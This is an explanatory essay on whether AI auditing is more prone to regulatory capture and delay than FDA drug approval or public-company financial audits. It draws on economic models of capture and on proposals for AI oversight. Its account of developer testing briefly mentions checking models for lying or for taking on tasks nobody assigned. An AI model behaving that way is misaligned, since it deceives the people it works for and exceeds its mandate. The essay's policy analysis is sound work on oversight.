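# Auditing large AI systems: is AI governance more exposed to capture and delay than drug and financial regulation?

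## How medicines, company accounts and AI models are checked

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and company practices that guide how AI systems are built, tested and used. Auditing is a young part of it, in which someone outside an AI company examines the company's systems and conduct and reports whether they are as safe as the company claims. Wherever people propose auditing, they worry that the companies may influence the audits to suit themselves and that the audits may come after the harm. Drug regulators and financial auditors have faced both problems for decades, so AI governance has a special problem only if it handles them worse than medicine and finance do.

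### The terms

In an audit, an outside party with access to non-public information checks whether a company's claims are true and its practices meet a standard. For example, an accounting firm goes through a retailer's contracts and bank records before vouching for its annual accounts. This access matters because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out, public information rarely shows under what conditions a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

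An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, such as giving it a series of hacking exercises and counting how many it solves. An auditor may use evaluations, but they don't show whether the company protects its models from theft or whether managers overruled the safety team.

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, distinguish first-party audits, which a company performs on its own products; second-party audits, which a customer or other contract partner performs or commissions; and third-party audits, which an ostensibly independent body performs. Some people call an audit third-party even when the audited company hired and paid the consultant who performed it.

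Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. Brundage and colleagues include those up to a year behind the best. OpenAI's Astra, new in September 2026, is an example today but may not remain one for long.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers rules or their enforcement away from the public interest and towards its own. An example would be drug makers lobbying a legislature into dropping a safety test that patients needed. Auditor capture occurs when a private auditor judges a company too leniently because it depends on that company's business. For example, an accounting firm might let a doubtful sales figure pass because the client could hire a rival next year.

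Delay covers three different losses of time:

- **In making a rule.** Americans had long been buying medicines when Congress, in the early 1960s, first required the evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" whose history WTTW's *FDA Will Drop Two-Study Requirement for New Drug Approvals* (2026) recounts.
- **In applying a rule to a product.** Before 1992, when drug companies began to pay fees towards the review of their products, an average decision on a new drug took 21 to 29 months, against about 10 now, according to Pharmacy Times (2025).
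- **In correcting a rule or decision after a failure.** The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, Raji and colleagues recall, and so overlooked far higher error rates for Asian and African American people.

Shortening one delay can lengthen another. For example, a quicker review gets a drug to patients sooner but may also allow a mistake that takes years to correct.

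### A medicine

New medicines in the United States go through approval regulation. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines this as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. A firm follows the regulator's testing rules because it cannot sell without the right results. It also tests more than it otherwise would, because the regulator's bar is probably higher than its own.

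The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US federal agency that regulates medicines, does little testing itself. A drug company must produce the evidence, and the agency's physicians, statisticians and chemists review it, according to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*.

Drug regulation begins years before any sale. After testing a drug in the laboratory and on animals, a company must file an application with the FDA before giving the first human dose. The application includes the animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for each trial. Agency staff have 30 days to review it and can impose a "clinical hold", for example if the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risks or if the investigators lack qualifications. Holds are rare, according to the FDA's *Step 3*; more often the agency sends comments and lets the trial proceed.

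Trials in people then run through three phases:

- Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people for several months, to find out what dose the body tolerates and what the acute side effects are. About 70% of drugs move on.
- Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients and lasts from several months to two years. It looks for signs that the drug works and for further side effects, and about 33% move on.
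- Phase 3 takes 300 to 3,000 patients and one to four years. It has the size to show whether there is a real benefit and to catch less common harms. Some 25 to 30% move on.

Multiply those shares and only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3.

The FDA has just changed how much proof it wants at the end of this process. For decades it read the 1960s law as requiring at least two good studies, and its public pages still say so. But in February 2026, two of its top officials announced a new default of one such study plus confirmatory evidence (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). The agency has since put the default into draft guidance. According to a law firm's advisory, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), reviewers will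 weigh factors including how persuasive the single trial is, how serious and how common the disease is, and whether a second trial would be ethical and practicable. Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug center for about 20 years, told WTTW that the scientific point was well taken; other former officials disliked the way the agency developed and announced the policy. One trial costs drug makers less than two, but the change would be an instance of capture only if the industry brought it about.

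After finishing its trials, the company files a new drug application, which must include every study from the animal work onwards. Reviewers can refuse an incomplete application. Otherwise, they have six to ten months to review it. Each specialist examines one part, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for what the FDA's *Step 4* calls "fabrication, manipulation, or withholding of data". The team makes a recommendation and a senior official decides. The agency may also consult an outside advisory committee or ask for more studies.

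A drug company pays for its own trials and contributes to the cost of the FDA's review. For fiscal year 2027, the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* put the fee at $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data, with exemptions for many rare-disease drugs and possible waivers for small firms. Drug companies therefore help to fund their regulator. But the fee is due on submission, whatever the FDA decides, and a company that dislikes the decision cannot seek approval for the US market from another regulator.

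The FDA's *Step 5* says it is impossible to have complete information about a drug's safety when it is approved. Monitoring therefore continues through post-market surveillance, the collection of reports and data on harms after a product is on sale. Patients, doctors and manufacturers report problems, and the agency can add warnings to the label, close a substandard factory or, in rare cases, take the drug off the market. A company that wants to change the formula, label or strength generally needs fresh approval. *Assist With Monitoring Safety*, from the US government research center NCATS, warns that many reports lack detail, that some harms never reach the database, and that nobody should use the database to calculate how often a side effect occurs.

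For serious diseases, the FDA can approve a drug before trials have confirmed its benefit. This "accelerated approval" is based on the drug's effect on a "surrogate endpoint", a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run trials to confirm the benefit while patients are already taking the drug. If those trials fail, the FDA may withdraw approval but does not have to.

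### A listed company's accounts

Finance has many kinds of overseer, including banking supervisors and credit rating agencies. The audit of a listed company, one whose shares trade on a stock exchange, most resembles what Brundage and colleagues want for AI. A private firm does this audit, rather than a state agency as with medicines.

A company's managers prepare its financial statements. The *In-Depth Guide to Public Company Auditing* from PwC, one of the largest audit firms, explains that managers are also responsible for internal controls over financial reporting, which are the company's safeguards against wrong figures. US securities law then requires an independent certified accountant to examine the annual statements. *All About Auditors* (2002), an investor guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, describes the accountant's job as examining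 what management has prepared.

The audit committee of a listed company's board, rather than its managers, formally chooses the auditor. Under rules that the SEC adopted in 2003, summarized in FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence*, an exchange generally may not list a company unless this committee consists of independent members and is directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. The U.S. Code requires the company to provide whatever funding the committee decides the auditor should get. The committee limits the managers' control over the auditor's pay, but it is still part of the company's board. The arrangement is therefore an auditee-pays model, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor.

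At the end of an audit, the auditor signs an opinion. The PCAOB's *AS 3101* requires a clean opinion to state that the financial statements "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position on the balance sheet date and its results for the period then ended. The word "material" allows for errors too small to matter to an investor. The opinion covers a period that has already ended, whereas a drug reviewer has to judge how a drug will affect patients who have not yet taken it. An auditor who cannot conclude that the statements are fairly presented withholds the clean opinion, but has no power to shut the business.

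Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the audits of public companies, according to the board's *Investor Bulletin*. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years, with a few exceptions. This schedule comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, according to PCAOB's *2026 Inspections Procedures*. According to its *Basics of Inspections*, staff choose most of the audits they examine because the risk of a serious misstatement looks high, and pick the rest at random. The audit firm has no say in the choice. Inspectors read the firm's working papers, interview the people who did the audit and look at how the firm protects its independence. The firm may respond to their criticisms before the report is published.

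Inspectors review only parts of selected audits and do not try to find every fault. A deficiency in their report may mean only that the auditor had too little evidence to vouch for the client's accounts, which may still have been correct.

### A frontier AI model

In 2026, the developer of a frontier model usually tests it, publishes a report and gives invited outsiders time to examine it before release. The developer runs this process and mostly decides what each step involves.

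An AI developer's own staff test a model first. They give it questions or scenarios and check the responses for dangerous abilities, for example in hacking or biology, and for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking on tasks that nobody assigned. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests, after which the developer may add safeguards, postpone the model or release it. The company often publishes the results in a "system card", a report that accompanies a new model. These cards can give little detail on how the company arrived at its results.

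Outside evaluators, including non-profit research groups and public bodies, assess AI models at the developer's invitation. Brundage and colleagues credit the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But private contracts set the terms, and developers can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the public can read.

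Outside evaluators of AI models also get little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with Astra before its release but says it got four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. These periods are much shorter than the FDA's six to ten months, although the comparison makes the FDA look slightly better than it should, because its reviewers read finished trials while most AI evaluators run their own tests.

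Payment arrangements between AI companies and their evaluators vary. METR, a prominent non-profit evaluator, says it takes no payment from AI companies, though it gets some use of their products without paying the full computing cost.

Very little of this is required by law, and no regulator has to approve a model before it is released. No law yet in force requires developers to use an outside evaluator. The European Union's AI Act recommends it for large developers, and an Illinois law will require audits from 2028. Parts of the in-house testing and disclosure are now mandatory for the largest developers in the EU and California. In late September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document containing a voluntary promise to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

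Checking an AI model only at release can miss internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, which can begin earlier. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can do harm even if it never leaves the company. A drug company, by contrast, needs permission before it gives a compound to its first volunteer. The differences grow after release, because AI developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it, so an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

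Brundage and colleagues grade AI audits on four levels of assurance. They place the best current practice on the lowest level, where the assessor relies heavily on information the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The second level requires deeper access and a review of the whole company. The top two levels, which would give increasing protection against deliberate deception, are not yet feasible. Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, but most checks on frontier models are still evaluations rather than full audits.

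| | Medicines (US) | Listed companies' accounts (US) | Frontier AI models (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | The company; the FDA reviews the data and inspects trial sites | An independent accounting firm examines what management prepared | The developer, plus outsiders whom it invites |
| **Who pays** | The company, for the trials and through a fee to the FDA | The company, at a price its audit committee sets | The developer for its own tests; terms for outsiders vary |
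| **Who can say no** | The FDA, before human trials and again before sale | The auditor, by withholding a clean opinion | The developer |
| **What happens after release** | Harm reports, further trials, new warnings, rarely withdrawal | The PCAOB inspects a selection of audits | The developer monitors and alters the model, under few legal duties |

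## The case that AI governance is more exposed

The argument that AI governance is especially exposed rests on how little overseers know about the systems they oversee. Set out in full, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier AI changes quickly, so rules and test results soon go out of date.
2. Some risks are deployment-only risks, which show themselves only once a system is in real use.
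3. AI auditing has no settled practice. Auditors have not agreed on which tests to run or what counts as a pass.
4. Overseers therefore depend on AI companies for much of what they know, and learn about problems late.
5. A company can more easily influence an overseer who depends on it for knowledge, and an overseer who learns late acts late.
6. AI governance is therefore more exposed to capture and delay than drug and financial regulation.

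The five premises are all about AI, but the conclusion compares AI governance with drug and financial regulation. A critic could accept all five and reply that those fields have the same problems, so each premise has to show how AI governance differs.

The argument about speed holds only if AI outpaces its overseers by more than drugs and finance outpace theirs. That is plausible compared with drugs, because a molecule stays the same after approval, so old trial results still apply to it. It is less obvious compared with finance, because a bank can change its holdings within a day.

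Medicines also have harms that appear only in use, which is why post-market surveillance exists. For such harms to make AI governance more exposed, tests before release must miss more of the serious harm from AI than from medicines, or the harm from AI must be harder to undo.

The lack of a settled audit practice counts against AI governance only if it is worse than a settled practice that works badly. Accountants have detailed standards, but these protect investors only if they help auditors detect false accounts. It also matters whether AI auditing will stay unsettled, since every kind of audit began without a settled practice.

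The FDA also depends on the companies it regulates, since it relies on drug makers' own trials. The case that AI governance is more exposed therefore depends on showing that AI's overseers are less able to check what companies give them, and on explaining why overseers who know less would also be easier to influence.

### What an FDA for AI would need

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) give the most detailed support for the premise about dependence. They list six conditions that make approval regulation workable in medicine and ask how far frontier AI meets them. A few of the facts have changed since then.

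Unlike a drug, an AI model is not a fixed product. A drug regulator approves a specific molecule. The law defines which molecules count as new, and every patient in a trial takes the same one, so the agency can pool results from thousands of people. But customers can fine-tune an AI model (train it further on other data) or build it into software that lets it do more. Either change can make the model more dangerous. Regulators then have to decide whether the altered model is a new product, and whether an incident involving one version is a warning about the others.

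*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an earlier draft of the argument, points out that if the definition of a regulated model is too broad, inspectors have so many models to examine that they overlook dangerous ones, while too narrow a definition lets dangerous models escape inspection.

Approval before release can also come too late for AI. Nobody is likely to steal and use an abandoned drug, but a model can do harm before its release if a thief copies its weights, the numbers that training produces. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should also need approval before a large training run.

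Drug regulators generally know who is working on what, because developing a drug is expensive and a company that wants a patent must claim its molecule. Each application also has a "sponsor", the company that submits it and answers for it, even if somebody else discovered the drug.

The makers of the leading AI models are also well known, but regulators know much less about how these companies work, partly because nobody has regulated them. Banks and drug makers have whole departments for dealing with regulators, and the reports these departments write make the companies easier to observe. OpenAI and Anthropic had already created positions or teams to document their assessment of catastrophic risks by the time Carpenter and Ezell wrote. Frontier AI partly meets this condition, and regulation would help it meet the rest.

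**Tests that measure risk.** Carpenter and Ezell think this may be the most important obstacle. Liver damage is a well-known danger of medicines. Doctors can define it, detect it, count the cases and say how often it leads to a transplant or death. Carpenter's draft expresses this with a simple model from insurance, in which the total harm by time *t* is the sum of the costs of all harmful events so far:

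X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of events and each Y is the cost of one. Suppose a drug injures the livers of two patients in every 10,000, at an average cost of $300,000. If a million people take it, the regulator can expect 200 injuries and $60 million of harm, and can weigh that against the benefits. But nobody has a sound estimate of how often an AI system would take control of a power grid or what that would cost, so the regulator can't calculate the expected harm.

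AI developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. This mostly finds faults that somebody has thought to look for. Finance has had the same problem. Carpenter and Ezell recall that the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which were meant to show whether institutions could survive a shock, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI does much worse than medicine on this condition, but the gap between AI and finance is smaller.

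An AI developer can run a test without telling anyone, and may not even keep a detailed record. In contrast, the FDA learns of every human trial from the application that precedes it, and hospitals, funding bodies and outside statisticians often know too. The EU and California now require AI developers to disclose some information, but far less than bank supervisors collect. US regulators track hundreds or even thousands of indicators for each bank every quarter, and government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022.

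Drug testing becomes harder to supervise after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Carpenter's draft adds a newer study of drugs approved between 2013 and 2016, which found that more than 70% of such commitments were late by the end of 2020. The FDA's advantage over AI's overseers is therefore greatest before a product goes on sale, when the company still needs the agency's approval.

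**Visible development.** It is difficult to sell a new medicine secretly, because patients want their insurers to pay, insurers pay for products on their lists, and drug enforcement agencies pursue unauthorized manufacturers. AI has nothing comparable, although training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners could notice it. That check would weaken if small laboratories found ways to build powerful models with less computing power, or if developers moved to countries that did not monitor training. Internal deployment is also difficult to detect, because it involves no outside customer.

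**A manageable industry.** There are many drug companies, but not too many to supervise, and only a few work on any one disease. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works better when a few large firms dominate. Rising training costs could give AI that structure, but more efficient methods could instead let small organizations develop or substantially alter models.

Medicine also has doctors, who decide which patients receive a drug and can be sued if they choose badly. AI has only early equivalents of a prescribing profession and liability law.

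### Uncertainty, spread and divided work

Some AI risks are hard even to describe. The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for cases in which people can list the possible events but cannot give their probabilities. For example, a regulator may be able to imagine an AI-designed virus but not say whether the chance of one is one in ten or one in a million. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may also involve a deeper uncertainty, in which the list itself is incomplete. They warn against assuming that future harms cannot exceed the worst on record.

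In his draft, Carpenter suggests that regulators should imagine disasters in detail, much as military planners do in war games, so that they know what to look for. He adds that a horrifying scenario does not by itself justify the strictest rule, because otherwise anyone could get any product banned by imagining a bad enough disaster.

A second difficulty is that harm from AI could cross borders. A country with strict rules might still be harmed by a model built in a country with lax ones, and lax rules might attract laboratories. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that international agreement would matter much more for AI than for medicines. The history of drug regulation is mildly encouraging. European countries long had weaker drug rules than the United States, but they moved towards the American standard, and many observers now think Europe is stricter.

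Responsibility for an AI system is also divided, since one company may train a model, another may fine-tune it and a third may offer it to the public. The third company makes decisions that affect safety but may lack the expertise, money and inside information to test the model properly. A regulator could examine the original model carefully without ever seeing the version that people use.

These points make a good case that AI's overseers can check less than the FDA can, but they do not show that AI companies would capture a regulator. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation fits frontier AI poorly, and even an honest, independent agency would face every problem they describe. Carpenter lists capture among the opening questions in the draft but does not answer that question.

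They also expect the fit to improve with what they call policy learning, in which regulators try a rule, study the results and change it. American drug regulation began this way. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect and remove medicines only after they went on sale. A 1938 law, which followed a series of crises and advances in pharmacology, required approval before sale. While judging safety under that law, officials developed much of the method for judging whether drugs worked, years before Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962.

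AI regulators could likewise start by making developers register their models and report incidents. They would learn which harms occur, which measurements predict them and how often developers break the rules. Carpenter's draft adds that early AI rules may be easier to reverse than drug rules, because fewer professions and businesses have formed around AI rules.

However, policy learning takes time. Drug approval took most of a century to develop, and Carpenter and Ezell concede that a catastrophe might be hard to recover from. Their history supports only the narrower conclusion that AI governance in 2026 is less able to check companies than drug regulation is in the same year. Drug regulation was also weak in 1906, so the difference may owe as much to age as to anything peculiar to AI.

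### Why hidden information is worth paying for

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, by the economists Laffont and Tirole (1988; published as a journal article in 1991), presents a mathematical model of one way an overseer's ignorance can lead to company influence.

The model has a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm knows how good its technology is, and the agency investigates and sometimes finds out. Congress decides what to pay the firm but relies on the agency for information. The agency cannot invent evidence, but it can hide what it has found by claiming that it found nothing.

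Suppose that Congress wants a monopoly to bring its costs down to a target. Cutting costs takes effort, and each further cut is harder than the last. Let the burden of an effort *e* be e²/2, in millions of dollars. With old technology, the firm needs an effort of 10 to hit the target, which is a burden of $50 million. With new technology it needs only 8, a burden of $32 million. (The figures are invented, but the steps follow the model.)

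1. Congress doesn't know which technology the firm has. It must offer $50 million, because a firm with old technology would refuse less.
2. A firm with new technology can accept the $50 million, bear a burden of $32 million and keep the difference of $18 million. Economists call this an information rent, a profit that comes from knowing something the other side does not.
3. Now the agency discovers the new technology. If it tells Congress, the rent disappears. If it keeps quiet, the firm keeps $18 million, so the firm would give up to $18 million for its silence.
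4. Open bribery is risky and uncommon. The firm is more likely to hold out the prospect of a job, cultivate friendships or refrain from criticizing the agency in public. Suppose a favour worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $2. The firm can then offer favours worth up to $9 million.
5. Congress can match the offer by giving the agency an extra $9 million when it exposes the new technology. It can also set an easier target. If the old technology needs an effort of 6 and the new one 4, the burdens are $18 million and $8 million. The rent falls to $10 million and the agency's reward to $5 million.

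The firm gains more from a silent agency when its hidden technological advantage, Δβ, is larger. The general formula for the rent is ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ), where ψ is the burden of effort. If Δβ were 4 instead of 2, as in the first case above, the rent would rise from $18 million to $32 million and the largest favour from $9 million to $16 million.

In the main version of the model, nobody pays a bribe, because Congress pays the agency enough to prevent it and reduces the rent. The public still loses, since the firm has a weaker reason to cut its costs. The absence of bribery is therefore poor evidence that the danger of capture does no harm.

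Laffont and Tirole's reasoning about monopolies also applies to an evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw in an AI model shortly before release. The company's rent would be the profit from releasing on time, and the evaluator might hope for future work or continued access. If nobody else can check the model, only the evaluator's report could keep the company from earning that profit.

The model also complicates the argument, because a company can buy silence only from somebody who knows something. If the agency in the example discovered the new technology only one time in ten, the firm would keep its $18 million the other nine times without influencing anyone. An AI evaluator with four days and little access may likewise know too little to be worth capturing. This ignorance weakens oversight, but companies would be more tempted to capture overseers as they learned more. Embedded evaluators,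 who see more than other outsiders, may therefore need more protection from the companies they work in.

Exposure to capture also depends on what happens when the overseer reports nothing. Laffont and Tirole consider a case in which Congress would rather go without the product than pay for old technology. The firm then gains nothing by pretending its technology is old, so its rent disappears. Drug approval is somewhat similar, because a medicine stays off the market by default. With a frontier model, the company is free to proceed if an evaluator finds nothing or claims to have found nothing. The contrast is only partial, since a drug company would still gain if a reviewer kept quiet about a side effect.

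An AI industry of five or six large developers would be easier to supervise than one of five hundred, but its developers could also lobby together more easily, which complicates Carpenter and Ezell's view of industry structure. Laffont and Tirole build on the political economist Mancur Olson's argument that members of a small group each have more at stake, and so more reason to organize. Large drug companies and banks have the same lobbying advantage.

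The model is limited evidence about AI. It assumes that Congress wants what is best for society, which Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification, and it leaves out pressure on lawmakers. Interviews with people in AI policy are more informative about that pressure. The model also applies to any industry with something to hide, so it suggests more capture in AI only where AI companies have more to gain from an overseer's silence or can reward that silence more cheaply.

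### Four ways to make companies reveal more

Governments could try to reduce the information gap by law. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the technical methods needed for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing exist, and whether the US government has the capacity to use them. It mostly leaves aside whether Congress would pass the laws.

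Disclosure rules require a company to reveal facts about its AI systems, but some of that information may be impossible to collect, and an agency needs experts to recognize what matters and check that it is true. A rule might also demand something that engineers can't reliably provide. For instance, many proposals would have developers put a hidden mark in AI-generated material so that people can identify it, but experts dispute how well this works, particularly for text.

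Registration requires developers to enter their models on an official list, which could give the government a better view of the industry. But the criteria for registering may not match the risks, and the agency could receive too many entries while some developers avoid the list.

Licensing, which would require a developer to get permission to build or operate a model, is the closest of the four to drug approval. According to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the same research, it would need a dedicated agency, criteria for who may hold a licence and standards for testing before release, all of which would take months or years to establish. Licensing could also burden small companies and leave the market to a few rich ones. The leading developers would then be shielded from competition, as they might be under a captured regulator, even if nobody had bent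 the rules for them.

The US government has since moved away from licensing. In June 2026 an executive order created a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators. The order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or clearance before release, according to a commentary from the Hoover Institution, a think tank. The president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. This is evidence of delay in making a rule, but it would be evidence of capture only if there were some sign that the companies brought it about.

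Auditing needs criteria that different auditors can apply in the same way, and these are hard to write for systems with so many uses. Guha and colleagues found no federal agency with the position or resources to audit AI. The government could rely on private auditors instead, but it would have to trust their independence and accuracy, which Guha and colleagues call "notoriously difficult" to secure.

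All four methods are supposed to make overseers less dependent on companies, yet each works well only if the overseer already has considerable expertise. This is good support for the premise about dependence, but it doesn't show that AI governance is more exposed than drug and financial regulation, because Guha and colleagues assess what is feasible for AI and don't compare it with those fields. They also don't think the problem is hopeless. They recommend systems for reporting harmful incidents and some form of official oversight of private auditors, and advise against creating one large new agency for AI.

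A delay in regulating AI is a failure only if an earlier rule would have targeted the right harm. In 2010, after scientists announced a cell with a computer-designed genome, commentators feared that amateurs would soon be making biological weapons at home. A later study by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics, so strict rules on them would have been premature and done little good.

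## The case that older sectors are captured and slow too

AI's overseers may struggle because they are new, but drug and financial regulators have failed in similar ways despite decades of experience. Credit-rating agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. In aviation, Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Fees from drug companies help fund the FDA, and some of its staff move on to jobs in the industry. Financial regulators took more than ten years to finish some of the rules Congress ordered after the 2008 crisis. These failures could be unrelated, but a stronger claim is that companies will try to win over any agency that can do them a favour, and that an old agency may be easier to win over than a young one.

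### How an industry acquires its regulator

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek and acquire regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but the idea has become closely identified with him.

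Governments have the power to coerce, which no company has. Stigler thought an industry could ask the government to use this power in four ways: to give it cash, keep out new competitors, hamper substitute products (butter producers would like the government to suppress margarine), or fix prices.

Barriers are often worth more to an industry than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then want a share of it. Stigler's example is the US limit on oil imports at the time, which refiners preferred to cash for this reason. The limit cost Americans $5 billion a year or more in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry.

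Voters put up with such arrangements because each loses little. The $5 billion came to about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans, which is hardly worth a campaign. A few refiners with millions at stake have good reason to lobby, fund politicians and offer them jobs afterwards. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to Mancur Olson, whose point about small groups also underlies Laffont and Tirole's model.

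Stigler offered evidence from several industries. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. The federal insurer of bank deposits had used its powers to cut the rate of entry into banking by 60%. Truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new licences to carry freight between states, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling.

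Stigler's most detailed test concerned state weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-distance freight to them. If the railroads influenced these limits, the strictest should have been in states where rail journeys were short, since trucks competed best there. He compared the states, allowing for how many trucks farmers had and how good the roads were. For each extra 100 miles in the average rail haul, a state's limit for four-wheel trucks was about 2,900 pounds higher. Rail haul, farm trucks and road quality together accounted for half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

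These results fit the theory but do not show who persuaded the legislators. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are stronger evidence that the railroads did. Trucks there could carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Still, a few cases that Stigler chose himself can't show what usually happens. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, pointing out that even rules that protect the public can shelter large companies (Conversable Economist, 2022). The FDA requires expensive proof that a drug is safe and effective, which a big drug maker can afford more easily than a small innovator. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which Congress passed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the market.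 Large firms have a reason to defend these rules even if they didn't push for them.

### Whether agencies weaken with age

Stigler's theory doesn't depend on an agency's age. The political scientist Marver Bernstein put age at the centre in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), a study of US federal commissions. He described a life cycle with four stages:

1. **Gestation.** A long-standing grievance or a crisis builds support for a law.
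2. **Youth.** The new commission is keen to use its powers but lacks experience, and the companies it faces are better organized.
3. **Maturity.** The public and Congress turn to other matters, so the companies become the commission's main audience. Its staff avoid conflict and rely on routine.
4. **Old age.** The commission protects the industry's existing firms, until a scandal forces a change.

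If Bernstein was right, an old regulator like the FDA should be more exposed to capture than a new AI agency, and the AI agency should become more exposed as it matures.

The FDA grew stronger for more than fifty years after the law of 1906, through the laws of 1938 and 1962. The life-cycle theory predicts instead that the agency would start out vigorous and then slowly retreat.

The FDA's later record is more mixed. Since 1992 the agency has decided on new drugs much faster, companies have fallen behind on studies they promised to do after approval, and one pivotal trial has become the default. All of this could be because the agency has grown closer to industry. But patients also want drugs sooner, and the FDA has kept its powers to stop a human trial and to refuse a drug.

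The life-cycle theory predicts long quiet periods in which financial regulators relax their supervision. The weak stress tests before the 2008 crisis fit this prediction. After the crisis, Congress tightened the rules, as it had in 2002 when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in response to accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

Bernstein's scheme is hard to test because it allows for such revivals, so any lax years count as ageing and any strict years as a fresh start. In Weingast's (1978) "political cycles" model, voters' attention matters more than age. Producers dominate an agency once its subject no longer affects how people vote, and a captured agency can recover when voters care again. The history of drug and financial regulation fits this model better than it fits a steady decline. Stigler's airline example also fits Bernstein's scheme badly,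 because the Civil Aeronautics Board kept newcomers out from the year it was created and so never had a vigorous youth.

According to American Heritage's *The Regulatory Agencies*, early commissions also often seemed to fail because the reformers who created them expected too much.

We therefore can't assume that experience has either protected older regulators or corrupted them. On Weingast's account, AI's overseers may have some protection in 2026 because so many people are watching. They would lose it if the public lost interest, as it often does in bank supervision between crises.

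### The prize in a central AI regulator

Some critics conclude that a central AI regulator with power over releases would itself be worth capturing. A licence to release frontier models would be a barrier to newcomers, and Stigler thought every industry with enough political power would seek such a barrier. The leading developers might even help write the requirements.

*The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, a 2023 R Street Institute paper by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, argues that regulators that make rules for a single industry run the highest risk of capture, partly because agency and industry both dislike disruption. It appeared shortly after a Senate hearing at which witnesses including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported some of the senators' ideas for regulating AI, among them licences for powerful systems. Thierer and Chilson argue that companies that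 shaped the first rules could use them to raise their rivals' costs. They would rather have existing agencies handle AI in the fields they know, such as transport and medicine. But they offer no data on which agencies are captured most often, and existing agencies might also be captured by the industries they regulate.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is less worried about capture by AI companies. He accepts that regulators of a complex technology tend to defer to the companies' experts, even without corruption, but observes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors.

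Ball worries more about the other groups that would lobby a regulator. AI threatens the business of lawyers, doctors, schools, banks and media companies, which include some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A central regulator would give them all one place to lobby. Lawyers, for example, might ask it to require that a licensed lawyer review any contract an AI system drafts. Ball thinks legislators should settle such conflicts openly, but fears they would leave them to a supposedly technical agency.

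Ball also argues that government agencies are slow to adopt new technology and that Congress may underfund even an agency that both parties support. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, for instance, has had too little money and outdated computer systems. He adds that companies may be reluctant to share secrets with a body that could punish them. He proposes that the government instead authorize several competing private bodies. Developers could choose to accept their oversight in return for protection from lawsuits over what users do with their models.

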